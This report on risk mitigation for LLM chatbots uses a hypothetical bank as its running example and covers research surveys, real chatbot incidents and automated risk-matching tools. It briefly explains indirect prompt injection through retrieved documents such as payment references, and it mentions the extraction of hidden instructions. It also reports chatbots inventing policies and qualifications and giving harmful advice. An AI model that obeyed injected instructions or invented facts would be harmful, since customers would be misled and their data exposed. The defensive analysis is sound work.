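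Coverage of the five dimensions differs by field. The ten healthcare studies cover all of them fairly evenly. All six cybersecurity studies discuss privacy, but none discusses transparency or accountability, so they would not help the bank decide who is responsible when its coding assistant introduces a security flaw. The count by field has no row for finance.

The proposed mitigations vary just as much. One healthcare study used zero-knowledge proofs to let a chatbot use patient data without exposing it. Such proofs show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In education, researchers tried a framework for responsible chatbots that helped students manage their own learning. A legal study tested the model GPT-2 for racial bias by hiding the mention of race in a text and comparing the probabilities it gave to "White" and "Black". Other researchers tried to reduce bias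 by changing the training data, the training method or the finished model's outputs. A bank that rents its model could probably change only the outputs.

Few of these ideas have much evidence behind them. Huang and colleagues found that 13 of the 39 studies included some empirical work, but only five fully evaluated a mitigation with clear outcome measures. The healthcare method exposed less patient data without making the chatbot perform worse, but only in controlled experiments. The education framework had only a small trial. The techniques against bias reduced measured bias but often failed to work across domains, so they may not work in a new deployment.

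A technique can also work well without coming into ordinary use. Federated learning lets several organisations train a model together without sharing their raw data, and ten competing pharmaceutical companies have used it on more than 2.6 billion data points. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 review in which only 5.2 per cent of federated learning studies had reached real clinical use.

About 87 per cent of the 39 studies report obstacles to putting mitigations into practice. Huang and colleagues group them into six kinds, and some studies report more than one:

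- *Technical problems* (17 studies), such as removing personal details from health records full of misspellings and abbreviations
- *Changing or inconsistent standards* (6 studies), such as advice that a new regulation makes out of date
- *Conflicts between values* (5 studies), such as openness about a system and the protection of trade secrets
- *Users' behaviour* (4 studies), such as people who follow a chatbot's health advice without checking it
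- *Data problems* (4 studies), such as reliance on papers that nobody has peer-reviewed
- *Legal problems* (3 studies), such as staff pasting confidential code into a chatbot

Many of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT, so some of the technical problems may be smaller now. The problems with users depend less on the model. If people ignore guidelines about health advice, the bank should not expect a notice under the chat window to make every customer confirm a due date.

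### Why risks and mitigations do not pair off

A risk can have several mitigations, each of which can also affect other risks. Huang and colleagues sort the proposed strategies into five groups, four of which serve two ethical dimensions each.

*Risks, Causes, and Mitigations of Widespread Deployments of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Sakib, Islam and colleagues, 2024) surveys 47 papers and lists causes for each risk, with mitigations for each cause. It lists three causes for privacy risks. If a model has memorised personal details, the developer can curate the training data. If the details leak from documents that the model looks up, the survey suggests a privacy-preserving way of tuning prompts. If the vendor trains its model on users' activity, users need a way to opt out. Each mitigation addresses one cause and may do nothing about the other two. A mitigation can also address more than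 one risk, as with smaller models and faster hardware, which the survey lists as a remedy for both high prices and carbon emissions.

The survey does not cover the deployment context, so the bank has to find out which causes are present in its own system. For example, if the bank's contract forbids the vendor from training on customers' chats, an opt-out adds little.

Similarly, in the mortgage example, looking up the payment schedule makes a wrong date less likely, a reminder to check the statement may stop the customer from believing a wrong date, and a refund reduces the damage. The lookup would also prevent wrong answers about balances and fees, which the bank lists as separate harms.

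Two mitigations for the same risk may also overlap. Suppose two automatic checks each catch half of all wrong dates. If they catch errors independently, together they catch 75 per cent. If they catch the same errors, together they catch only 50 per cent, and the bank gains nothing from the second check. The bank can't work out the combined rate from separate test results for each check.

### How a mitigation can increase another risk

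Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up records before answering, is a common remedy for confabulation. It also gives the model access to information it did not have before. Sakib and colleagues report that systems using Llama-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5-turbo could expose private data from the documents they retrieved.

Retrieval also exposes a system to *indirect prompt injection*. An attacker hides instructions in a document that the system is likely to retrieve, and the model may follow them as if they came from a user. According to NIST, security researchers have shown that such attacks can steal proprietary data. At the bank, a fraudster might put instructions in the reference field of a payment to another customer, and the assistant would read them when that customer asked about recent transactions.

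The formula for residual risk can include such side effects if *e* is allowed to be negative. In an invented example, wrong dates cost a bank's customers £6,000 a month and leaks of private data cost them £500. Retrieval prevents 80 per cent of the harm from wrong dates, which leaves £1,200, but raises the harm from leaks to £2,500, so *e* for leaks is −4. The total falls from £6,500 to £3,700, so retrieval is worth having, but customers' privacy is much worse. If the bank then restricts each lookup to the records of the logged-in customer, and this prevents 90 per cent of the leaks, the harm from them falls to £250 and the total to £1,450. A bank that assessed retrieval only as a remedy for confabulation would have no reason to add the restriction.

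Protecting privacy can in turn make a system less fair. A developer can avoid training on real customers' conversations by using synthetic ones, which a model generates to resemble the real ones. NIST recommends considering synthetic data to protect privacy, but warns that relying on it too heavily can make unusual cases disappear from the new model's outputs. For the bank, those cases might include a customer who writes in dialect or a widow asking about a joint mortgage, who would then get worse answers. Checking for this problem would also reduce privacy, because the bank would need to know which customers belong to which groups.

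Some mitigations reduce the measured bias more than the actual bias. Huang and colleagues describe a 2019 critique, by Gonen and Goldberg, of methods for removing bias from word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language system. The methods scored well on the measures their designers had chosen, but often hid the bias without removing it. If the bank used such a method and tested it with the designers' measure, it would overestimate *e* and might stop looking for a bias that still affected its customers. A different test, preferably one based on the loan questions its customers ask, would be more likely to reveal the bias.

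## Incidents in deployed chatbots and a procedure drawn from them

An airline, a charity, a city government and a beauty clinic each released a public chatbot with some safeguard in place, and each chatbot still gave seriously wrong answers. Court rulings, an audit and press investigations record what happened. *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024), written for the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, uses 52 incidents to build a procedure for choosing mitigations. The bank can apply this procedure to its public assistant.

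### Air Canada's refund advice

This case comes from the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling from British Columbia. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the support chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced prices after a death in the family. According to the chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. In fact, the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt paid about 1,630 Canadian dollars for two flights, applied for a partial refund within a week and did not get one.

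The error falls under false or misleading information. The safeguard was a link from the words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer to a page with the correct rule, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the rule there. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. It also rejected Air Canada's suggestion that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people, and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

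A link to the source helps only readers who doubt the answer, and Moffatt had no reason to doubt this one because it came from the airline's own site and named the form to fill in. Customers are also unlikely to ask about a rule they think they already know. Moffatt phoned the airline that day to ask how large the discount would be, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned late claims.

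Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the chatbot may not have used AI, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release. The case is therefore good evidence about how customers rely on a company's chatbot, but weak evidence about how LLMs fail.

### Tessa and the supplier's upgrade

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, funded researchers to build Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, said in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) that the original version could only choose among prewritten replies because AI "isn't ready for this population". In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a feature that could generate new answers. Cass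 says NEDA's contract covered the change, but NEDA says nobody told it and it would have refused.

In May 2023 NEDA was closing its human helpline and promoting Tessa as a prevention resource. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. The replies suggested losing one to two pounds a week, eating no more than 2,000 calories a day and cutting daily intake by 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA took Tessa offline less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

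As Maxwell pointed out, this advice might sound harmless to most people, but a focus on weight loss worsens an eating disorder. The DeepMind taxonomy's example of bad medical advice therefore describes the failure better than the label "false or misleading information" does. A filter for toxic language would probably have let the replies through, because they were dangerous only to vulnerable users.

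Prewritten replies are one of the strictest mitigations, and Tessa lost this protection when Cass added a generative feature. The researchers had tested the scripted version, so their results could not show whether the new feature was safe. Complaints from users did not solve the problem either. In October 2022 the head of another eating-disorder charity reported that Tessa was urging her to choose "healthy" snacks, and the wording soon disappeared. Cass attributes the wording to the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it. Early in 2023 Cass corrected another answer, which came from the generative feature. Both repairs dealt with single answers and left the feature running.

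### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners find and follow the city's rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 official web pages. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), reporters who tested it got answers that employers could take workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city. Another answer was that landlords need not accept tenants on rental assistance, although, according to Quartz, the city has banned such discrimination since 2008, with some exceptions.

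This was again false information, but it put other people at risk as well as the users. A restaurant owner who followed the advice could face a penalty, and the waiters would lose their tips and might never learn that a chatbot was involved.

As safeguards, the city used official pages as the chatbot's source and provided links, a feedback form and a notice that the chatbot might sometimes produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". After the press reports, the city made the warning more prominent and told users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, and the chatbot said yes. Even if the chatbot had not contradicted the warning, the warning would have had limited value, because a business owner who must check every answer against the official pages could start with those pages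 instead.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes continuing problems with the chatbot, which often failed to answer questions it was supposed to cover. The technology office's own review of 48 such questions found that 23 got no answer. When auditors asked about business rubbish collection, the chatbot replied that it knew only about city government topics, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked the same question again. A question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" failed, but "5 year old kid" worked. The auditors warned that people with learning disabilities or limited English might get worse service. The city appears to have narrowed the range of questions after the 2024 reports, which may explain some of these refusals. If so, a measure against bad legal advice worsened another listed risk,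 unequal performance.

The two offices also disagreed about how often the chatbot failed. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The technology office put negative feedback at about 2.25 per cent of all responses, and the comptroller put it at 71 per cent of ratings. Both figures are consistent with the same 50 negative ratings. Using the first as a failure rate means assuming that users were satisfied with every answer they didn't rate. The second covers only the 3 per cent of questions that drew a rating, and annoyed users may be more likely to leave one. A feedback button can therefore reveal particular errors but is a poor way to measure how often they occur.

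The office also claimed more than 95 per cent accuracy, but it had left some questions out of the calculation. The auditors counted all questions asked in August, and their figures ranged from 84.8 to 92.7 per cent. At roughly 1,100 questions a month, about 80 to 170 do not get an accurate answer. When the auditors recommended red teaming, the office replied that it already did this, but the evidence it supplied was a one-page summary of a 2023 test.

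In January 2026, after the chatbot had been in beta testing for more than two years, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said that cutting it could save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February, with a notice that its "beta test has ended", according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

### A German clinic's invented specialists

Aesthetify, a German company that offers beauty treatments, used a chatbot on its website to answer questions and book appointments. In April 2025 somebody asked it whether the company's managing directors, two doctors known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes, and when asked which specialist title they held, it named one that does not exist in Germany. It ended each answer by offering an appointment. Neither doctor had completed any specialist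 training. The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued the company, won in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in May 2026, and has published the judgment.

The risk was to patients who might choose a doctor because of a false qualification. German law on unfair competition covers misleading statements capable of influencing a customer's decision, so the court did not need proof that any patient had made such a choice.

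The safeguard was accurate source material. The company said its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's website texts and frequently asked questions, and nobody disputed that these made no false claims about the two directors. But the site had advertised the specialist titles of other doctors at the clinic, and the model may have attached one of those titles to the directors. The company also argued that customers know AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' correct profiles. The judges knew of no evidence for this and thought that many consumers particularly trust a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people.

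After a warning letter, the company instructed the model to answer neutrally when a question contained the word *Facharzt* (medical specialist), and added a filter to remove the word from its replies. The court reasoned that the company could have made such an easy fix before launch, since patients were obviously going to ask about qualifications. The bank can draw up a similar list of obvious questions, about fees, interest rates and payment dates, and test them first. However, the clinic's filter may also suppress true answers about doctors who do hold the title, and it would miss a false claim worded differently.

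The court did not decide whether a company is responsible for answers that a user provokes with leading questions. The judgment was also not final as of June 2026, according to a law firm's case summary, CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be starting to hold companies strictly liable for their chatbots, meaning liable even if they were not careless. Two small cases are weak evidence of such a trend, especially since the Canadian tribunal did find a lack of reasonable care. But neither company succeeded in disclaiming responsibility for its chatbot, and a bank should not expect to.

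### What incident records can establish

In April 2025, customers of Cursor, an AI coding tool, complained that it kept logging them out. A support bot that signed its emails "Sam" replied that this was expected under a new policy, but no such policy existed. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a customer posted about it on two online forums, users reportedly cancelled subscriptions, and a co-founder admitted the error. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports grouped by incident, lists the case as *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")*. Its summary uses "allegedly" and "reportedly" because the editors rely on what others have published.

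An entry like this can show that a type of failure happens, and often how it happens. One good record is enough to refute a vendor who calls the failure impossible. But an entry doesn't give the failure rate, which requires the number of conversations as well as the number of errors. About 2,500 people had used Tessa, but Gizmodo relays Maxwell's point that outsiders cannot tell how many of them received harmful advice. A psychologist who tried Tessa separately got similar replies, which suggests that Maxwell's conversation was not an isolated case, but the number of people affected could still be ten or a thousand.

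The database also depends on what journalists hear about and choose to cover. Cursor's customers are programmers, who readily post complaints online, but a pensioner who pays a mortgage late because of a chatbot may blame their own memory and not complain. Of the 52 incidents that Stanley and Lettie selected, only about nine involve an organisation using a chatbot to serve its own customers, job applicants or the public. Most of the others concern general assistants such as ChatGPT or companion apps such as Replika. Only one comes from a financial company. A PayPal user reported that the company's chatbot had described a declined transaction that never took place.

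Some harms are almost invisible in a single conversation. If an assistant steers women towards smaller loans, each customer has only her own answer and nothing to compare it with. Stanley and Lettie found no incidents of biased recommendations in the database and had to add that category from other sources. They also note that most reports of harm to users' wellbeing lack firm evidence that the harm occurred.

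Summaries can also introduce errors. OECD's *German Court Holds Doctors Liable for AI Chatbot's False Medical Claims* (2026), an entry with a machine-written summary in an international incident monitor, describes the two doctors as liable, but the defendant in the judgment is their company. Researchers who use incident records to test matching software or fill in risk reports inherit such errors along with the gaps in coverage.

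A record also cannot show whether a different mitigation would have worked, because nobody can rerun a conversation such as Maxwell's with a human reviewer in place. The German case comes closest, since the false titles stopped after the company changed its chatbot, but it compares only one word on one website before and after the change.

### How LILAC works

Stanley and Lettie call their resource LILAC, short for List of Interventions for LLM-Assisted Chatbots. In June 2024 they searched the database for "chatbot" or "LLM" and found 135 incidents. They kept the 52 in which a chatbot's output led or could have led to a negative outcome, excluding problems such as stolen accounts. They sorted the failures into ten categories and linked each to some of 30 mitigations.

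| Risk category | Example | Mitigations linked |
|---|---|---|
| False information | Air Canada's refund rule | 22 |
| Performative utterances (unintended deals or commitments) | A car dealer's chatbot "agreed" to sell a car for $1 | 6 |
| Information enabling malicious actions | Criminals used ChatGPT to write malware | 6 |
| Bad advice or failure to help | Tessa's diet tips | 25 |
| Leakage | Testers extracted Bing Chat's hidden instructions | 9 |
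| Toxic and disrespectful content | A delivery firm's chatbot swore and criticised the firm | 16 |
| Biased statements and recommendations | None in the database | 19 |
| Inappropriate role | A Catholic group's chatbot posed as a priest | 14 |
| Emotional bonds | Replika companions changed suddenly and distressed users | 8 |
| Object of fantasy, violence and abuse | Users abused Replika companions and posted the results | 7 |

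Working from incidents revealed the risk of performative utterances, in which the text itself makes a promise. The NIST profile has no counterpart to this risk, but it covers problems with suppliers' components, which LILAC does not. LILAC classifies the Tessa incident as bad advice, so a deployer who used only its ten categories could overlook the unannounced upgrade.

The mitigations come from academic papers, informal interviews and commercial products, and Stanley and Lettie describe this second search as not entirely systematic. They arranged the mitigations by the point in a conversation at which each one acts:

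- *The whole service* (5), such as disclaimers, user feedback and transfer to a human
- *The user's message* (4), such as confirming what the user meant or rejecting certain requests
- *The choice of reply* (4), such as giving prewritten answers to some questions
- *Generation* (4), such as better prompts, cleaner source documents and red teaming
- *Automated checks of the output* (4), such as guardrails or comparing several models' answers
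- *Human review* (2), before or after the user sees the reply
- *Display* (7), such as cautious wording, citations and suggested questions

The arrangement follows the "Swiss cheese" model from safety research. Each mitigation is a slice with holes, and an error causes harm only if it passes through a hole in every slice. In Moffatt's case, the link and the telephone line both depended on the customer doubting the chatbot, so neither stopped the error.

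Like NIST's tags, LILAC's links are weak evidence that a mitigation works. Stanley and Lettie linked a mitigation to a risk if they found an example of it being used for that risk, or could explain to each other how it might reasonably help. Disclaimers are linked to eight of the ten risks although, according to a footnote, controlled studies do not support the claim that they affect users. Output guardrails are the only mitigation linked to all ten, but they detect some kinds of content much better than others.

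The protocol has four steps:

1. Choose a priority risk from the list.
2. Go through each point in the conversation and write down the mitigations that the chatbot has or could have there.
3. Choose among them according to the project's priorities and resources.
4. Record which mitigations the system uses for each risk.

Four questions help with the third step: how much staff time is available, how many answers the organisation will write in advance, whether it can afford several model queries per message, and which mitigations its software platform supports.

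### A constructed match for the bank's public assistant

The bank and all the figures in this example are invented. The bank's call centre can take some transferred chats but cannot approve every reply, which rules out full human review. The bank will not pay for several models to answer each question, which rules out any comparison between models. It is willing to write answers in advance for high-stakes topics, and its vendor's platform can filter both messages and replies.

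For the first step, the bank chooses three failures to address: a wrong mortgage payment date (false information), a promise that nobody authorised (a performative utterance) and harmful advice to a customer who is behind on payments (bad advice). It has not chosen biased recommendations, and incident records contain almost nothing about them, so the bank needs to test for them separately, for example by sending the chatbot the same loan question from customers who differ only in sex or postcode.

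| Risk | Mitigation | Who can apply it | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payment date | Recognise questions about dates and answer with a fixed sentence, filled in from the payment system | The bank's engineers, with wording from the mortgage team | Unusual wording may slip past to the model |
| Wrong payment date | Ask which account the customer means | The bank's engineers | One more step for everyone |
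| Unauthorised promise | Filter replies for offers and waivers, and give a link to the application form instead | The vendor supplies the filter; the bank's lawyers define a promise | Blocks true statements about waivers already granted |
| Unauthorised promise | Have people try to extract promises before launch | Testers hired by the bank | Takes time and finds only the tricks they try |
| Harmful advice on arrears | Detect signs of hardship, give a prewritten reply and offer a transfer to staff | The arrears team writes the reply; the call centre provides staff | Longer queues, and some customers may feel judged |

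*Payment dates.* Customers ask 20,000 questions about payment dates a month, and the model alone would answer 400 of them wrongly. The bank's software recognises 95 per cent of the questions and answers them with the fixed sentence, which is always correct if the payment record is. The other 1,000 go to the model. If errors are spread evenly, 20 wrong dates remain, so *e* is 0.95. But the software will mostly miss oddly phrased questions, which the model may also find harder, as MyCity's trouble with word order suggests. If 100 of the 400 errors fall among those 1,000 questions, 100 wrong dates remain and *e* is only 0.75. The bank can have staff check a sample of the missed questions to see which figure is closer. It should also show a link to the payment schedule, but Moffatt's experience is a reason not to count on customers opening it.

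*Promises.* LILAC links only six mitigations to this risk, and none of them limits what a chatbot can do with other software. The bank should add such a limit by giving the assistant no power to issue refunds or change accounts. This prevents unauthorised payments, but the assistant could still make unauthorised promises, and Air Canada had to compensate a customer who relied on a statement about refunds. The filter will miss some promises because they are worded unexpectedly. The complaints team could honour those that a customer reasonably relied on, which would move the loss from the customer to the bank. But if a customer tricks the assistant into offering a house for £1, the bank's lawyers would have to decide how to respond without much guidance from the courts.

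*Advice on arrears.* Suppose 600 chats a month come from customers who are behind on payments. Suggesting a new loan to combine their debts might help some of them but could ruin others, much as Tessa's diet tips were dangerous mainly to the people it was meant to serve. The detector recognises 70 per cent of these chats, or 420. It also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 50,000, or 1,000 chats. If every flagged customer accepted a transfer and each call took 15 minutes, staff would need 355 hours a month, 250 of them for false alarms. The bank could reduce these hours by showing all 1,420 customers the prewritten reply and transferring only those who ask, but someone ashamed of their debts may not ask.

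The Tessa case suggests another measure that LILAC does not include. The bank's contract should require the vendor to give notice before changing the model or switching on a new feature, and the bank should repeat its tests each time. Its procurement team can negotiate the clause, but this would slow updates, including those that fix security flaws.

In the fourth step, the bank records these choices and the remaining risk. Each month, that risk includes 20 to 100 wrong payment dates, an unknown number of promises in wording the filter does not recognise, and 180 chats in which a customer in arrears gets whatever advice the model generates. LILAC has no threshold for acceptable risk, so a named manager must accept the remaining risk or delay the launch. The 180 chats are the strongest reason for delay, because the bank does not know how many would end in harmful advice.

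## Automated matching of risks to a described use

The bank picked its three priority failures by reading incident records and thinking about its customers. Several research teams have written software that does part of this work. The user types in a use case, such as "an assistant on a bank's website that answers questions about accounts, fees and loans", and the software returns a list of applicable risks, sometimes with mitigations. Most of these tools rely on a language model's judgement, so the bank needs to know how often the list is right, but few developers have measured this.

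### Asking a model for a list

*GUARD-D-LLM* (Narayanan and Vishwakarma, 2024) describes an early tool that uses 30 LLM agents to assess a use case against 30 broad risks compiled from earlier taxonomies. The user fills in a table about the data, the model, the users and the monitoring. The agents rate each risk's severity and likelihood, while another agent searches the web for known drawbacks of the tools and datasets in the table. The software drops the minor risks, ranks the rest and suggests mitigations for them. Narayanan and Vishwakarma published no measurement of the tool's accuracy, and they warn that it cannot determine whether a mitigation would reduce a risk.

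IBM's Risk Atlas Nexus, since renamed AI Atlas Nexus, is an open-source tool that works with several risk taxonomies. The version described in *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) has nine, including those of IBM, NIST and MIT. The user describes the use case and chooses a taxonomy and a language model. The model then lists potentially relevant risks for the user to review. The list for one example, a medical chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms and gives advice, includes data privacy and confabulation.

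The list of risks depends on how the user sets up the tool. According to IBM's *Risk identification*, part of the software's documentation, users can limit the number of risks and supply worked examples for the model to imitate. IBM's sample describes almost the same medical chatbot and lists 12 risks for it. About half of them concern transparency about the model or its data. Hallucination is missing, although IBM's taxonomy has an entry for it and a wrong answer about symptoms could injure a patient. A model that imitated this example might leave hallucination off the bank's list too.

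Vejsbjerg and colleagues report over 5,700 visits to their online demonstration and positive informal feedback, but they don't report how often the lists are right. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) ranks IBM's catalogue and tools among the most operationally serious of the published frameworks, but this ranking is not independent because IBM has built the Eticas taxonomy into the tool.

### From a risk to its mitigations

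Risk Atlas Nexus stores risks and mitigations in a *knowledge graph*, a database of entries with labelled links between them. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of mitigation in the graph. *Detectors* are guardrails that run alongside a system and look for problems such as social bias or prompt injection. *Recommended actions* are mostly organisational steps, which the team took from NIST's work. In November 2025 the graph held 556 risks, 254 actions and 17 risk controls such as detectors, according to IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*.

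The quickstart guide looks up "toxic output", IBM's entry for hateful, abusive or obscene text, and finds no actions linked to it. It then follows links to related risks in other catalogues and collects their actions. This produces 47 results, or 36 without duplicates. Some have little to do with a bank's chatbot. One of the related risks is NIST's entry on obscene and abusive *imagery*, so its actions are included even though the chatbot only writes text. The first action on the list is to consider certain factors when defining risk tiers, which would not stop the chatbot from producing toxic text.

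The links also start from the risk, so the use case does not affect which actions are suggested once the model has listed the risks. If toxic output appears on the lists for both of the bank's assistants, both get the same 36 actions, although one talks to the public and the other helps trained engineers write code. The tool could save the bank a lot of reading across catalogues, but it does not estimate how much harm each action would prevent, so the bank still has to choose among the 36.

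### How LITMUS checks a claim about risk

A plain list of risks also comes without evidence. Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *LITMUS*, tried to supply it. This team from IBM adapted *FactReasoner* (2025), a method for checking the facts in long answers from a language model. LITMUS works in five steps:

1. *State the claim.* For a risk *r* and a use case *u*, the software writes "*r* is a risk in *u*". The risks are the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy.
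2. *Divide it.* A language model splits the use case into parts and writes a smaller claim, called an *atom*, for each part.
3. *Retrieve evidence.* The software searches the web for passages about each atom.
4. *Weigh the evidence.* It links each passage to the atoms that the passage supports or contradicts, and calculates the probability that each atom is true given all the passages.
5. *Give a verdict.* The score is the share of atoms that the evidence supports. If it is above 0.5, the verdict is "supporting", and otherwise it is "contradicting".

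The verdict can depend on how the model divides a claim into atoms. For the bank, the claim might be "false or misleading information is a risk in an assistant that answers questions about accounts, fees and loans". If LITMUS divided this into three atoms, for accounts, fees and loans, and found support for two, the score would be 0.67 and the verdict "supporting". If it divided the claim into two atoms and found support for one, the score would be 0.5 and the verdict "contradicting".

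The weighing step can also produce too much confidence. In one published example, LITMUS assesses whether unfair discrimination is a risk in a car's voice-command system. It makes two atoms, retrieves 14 passages, gives each passage a probability of 90 per cent and supports both atoms, with an average probability of 0.999999. In a simplified calculation, an atom starts at even odds, and each independent passage that supports it with 90 per cent probability multiplies the odds by nine. Two passages give odds of 81 to 1, and five give 59,049 to 1. But only one of the 14 titles mentions speech recognition. Most of the others, including a *Forbes* column and a software company's guide, discuss bias in AI or self-driving cars in general. Articles that repeat the same general point are not independent evidence about a voice-command system. The 0.999999 is also not the probability that the system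 will discriminate against a driver.

### The test on 320 pairs

Tirupathi and colleagues tested LITMUS on 320 pairs of a use case and a risk, 200 of which came from the AI Incident Database. A language model rewrote each incident as a short, anonymous description of a planned system, as if nothing had gone wrong yet, and the team counted the risk behind the incident as relevant. No database records risks that do not apply to a use case, so the team had ChatGPT invent 120 pairs of this kind, five for each subdomain, such as environmental harm paired with an offline spell-checker.

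They worded each claim positively ("is a risk") and negatively ("is not a risk"), and gave the same claims to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, without the LITMUS steps. They compared the two with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. F1 scores on this test should be compared with a baseline, because the risk is relevant in 200 of the 320 pairs. A program that called every risk relevant would have a precision of 0.625 and a recall of 1, so its F1 would be 0.77 without any knowledge of the use case.

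| Method | Wording | Risks found, of 200 | False alarms, of 120 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LITMUS | Positive | 196 | 33 | 0.91 |
| Plain model | Positive | 199 | 32 | 0.92 |
| LITMUS | Negative | 177 | 11 | 0.91 |
| Plain model | Negative | 200 | 55 | 0.87 |
| Call every risk relevant | Either | 200 | 120 | 0.77 |

With positive wording, LITMUS and the plain model perform about equally well, and both are much better than the baseline. With negative wording, the plain model gives more false alarms than LITMUS.

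LITMUS's F1 score stays stable when the wording changes, and Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that LITMUS is not sensitive to wording. However, the change removed 22 false alarms and added 19 missed risks, so LITMUS changed its verdict on at least 41 of the 320 pairs. By the same calculation, the plain model changed its verdict on at least 24. The two kinds of mistake also differ in importance, because a false alarm takes the bank time to read, while a missed risk may reach customers. The paper also reports an accuracy of 0.94 for LITMUS with negative wording, but the paper's own counts give 0.89.

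The comparison can't show how much the retrieval step contributes, because LITMUS runs on a different model, Llama 3.3. A fairer test would have given Llama the same claims without retrieval.

LITMUS has a clearer advantage in its sources. The team checked 75 citations that GPT-OSS-120B gave for its answers. Only a third had the title of a real paper, and 19 per cent had the right author, year, venue and link. LITMUS links to pages it has retrieved and can show passages on both sides. A risk officer who doubts a verdict can read the evidence behind it, which is a good reason to use LITMUS even if its verdicts are no more accurate.

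### How well the test pairs represent real decisions

The invented pairs are probably easier to judge than the bank's real cases. An offline spell-checker, for example, obviously does little environmental harm. It is harder to decide whether unequal performance is a risk for the bank's coding assistant, because some engineers may write their prompts in a second language.

At least one invented pair also has a doubtful label. It describes a system that decides who can get credit using only records of income and spending, and unfair discrimination is labelled as irrelevant to it. But income and spending can differ between men and women or between ethnic groups, so the system could still disadvantage one of them. A method that flagged discrimination here would lose a point for an answer that many bank regulators would want.

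The incident pairs have weaknesses too, since a language model may have chosen some of the "correct" risks. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 149*, which appears in the test, marks its MIT label as "Machine-Classified". According to MIT, the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot comparison with experts that covered only ten incidents.

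LITMUS also searches today's web, which contains news about many of the incidents in the test. Removing the company's name from the description does not remove those articles from the search results. This may make it easier for LITMUS to confirm a known risk than to warn about one before a launch.

If the test's error rates held for the bank, LITMUS would be a useful first filter. Suppose ten of the 24 subdomains apply to the public assistant. With positive wording, LITMUS would find nearly all ten and wrongly flag about four of the other 14. Each pair takes two to three minutes on a laptop, so the whole list would take about an hour.

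### What the experts checked

Three experts also reviewed 50 records and answered three questions about each one. Each record contained a use case, an atom, a passage and LITMUS's label for how the passage relates to the atom.

| Question | Mean agreement between two experts | LITMUS matches the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Does the atom fit the use case? | 87% | 49 of 50 |
| Is the passage relevant to the atom? | 67% | 38 of 47 |
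| Is the label "supports" or "contradicts" correct? | 62% | 42 of 49 |

Across the three questions, two experts agreed 72 per cent of the time on average, and LITMUS matched the majority in 88 per cent of cases. The totals in the last column differ because a few records had no majority. Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that LITMUS performs about as well as expert reviewers.

This conclusion is too strong. The first figure compares one expert with another, while the second compares LITMUS with a majority vote, which smooths out individual mistakes. The sample form also showed the experts LITMUS's label before asking whether it was correct, which may have encouraged them to accept it. They judged single passages, so their answers do not show whether LITMUS reached the right verdict on a whole use case or missed a risk. The review does suggest that LITMUS divides use cases sensibly and that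 its choice of evidence is less reliable.

### The house-price error

One of the missed risks comes from the American property company Zillow, which used software to estimate home values and bought some of the homes to resell. In November 2021 it announced it would close its home-buying business and cut a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated" (Fortune, 2021). The AI Incident Database lists the risk as a lack of capability or robustness.

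The anonymous version describes a model that forecasts house prices to help users make informed decisions. LITMUS searched for evidence that such a model risked lacking capability or robustness. It found a passage reporting that machine learning had predicted house prices "with high levels of accuracy", labelled the passage a contradiction and rejected the risk.

The passage does not contradict the claim, because a model can be accurate in a study and still fail when the market changes. Researchers tend to publish methods that work, so a search of the literature for a technology's weaknesses will also find many reports of its success. LITMUS made a similar mistake with exam-grading software when it counted a proposal for a "robust, scalable solution" to monitoring students' performance as evidence against the risk.

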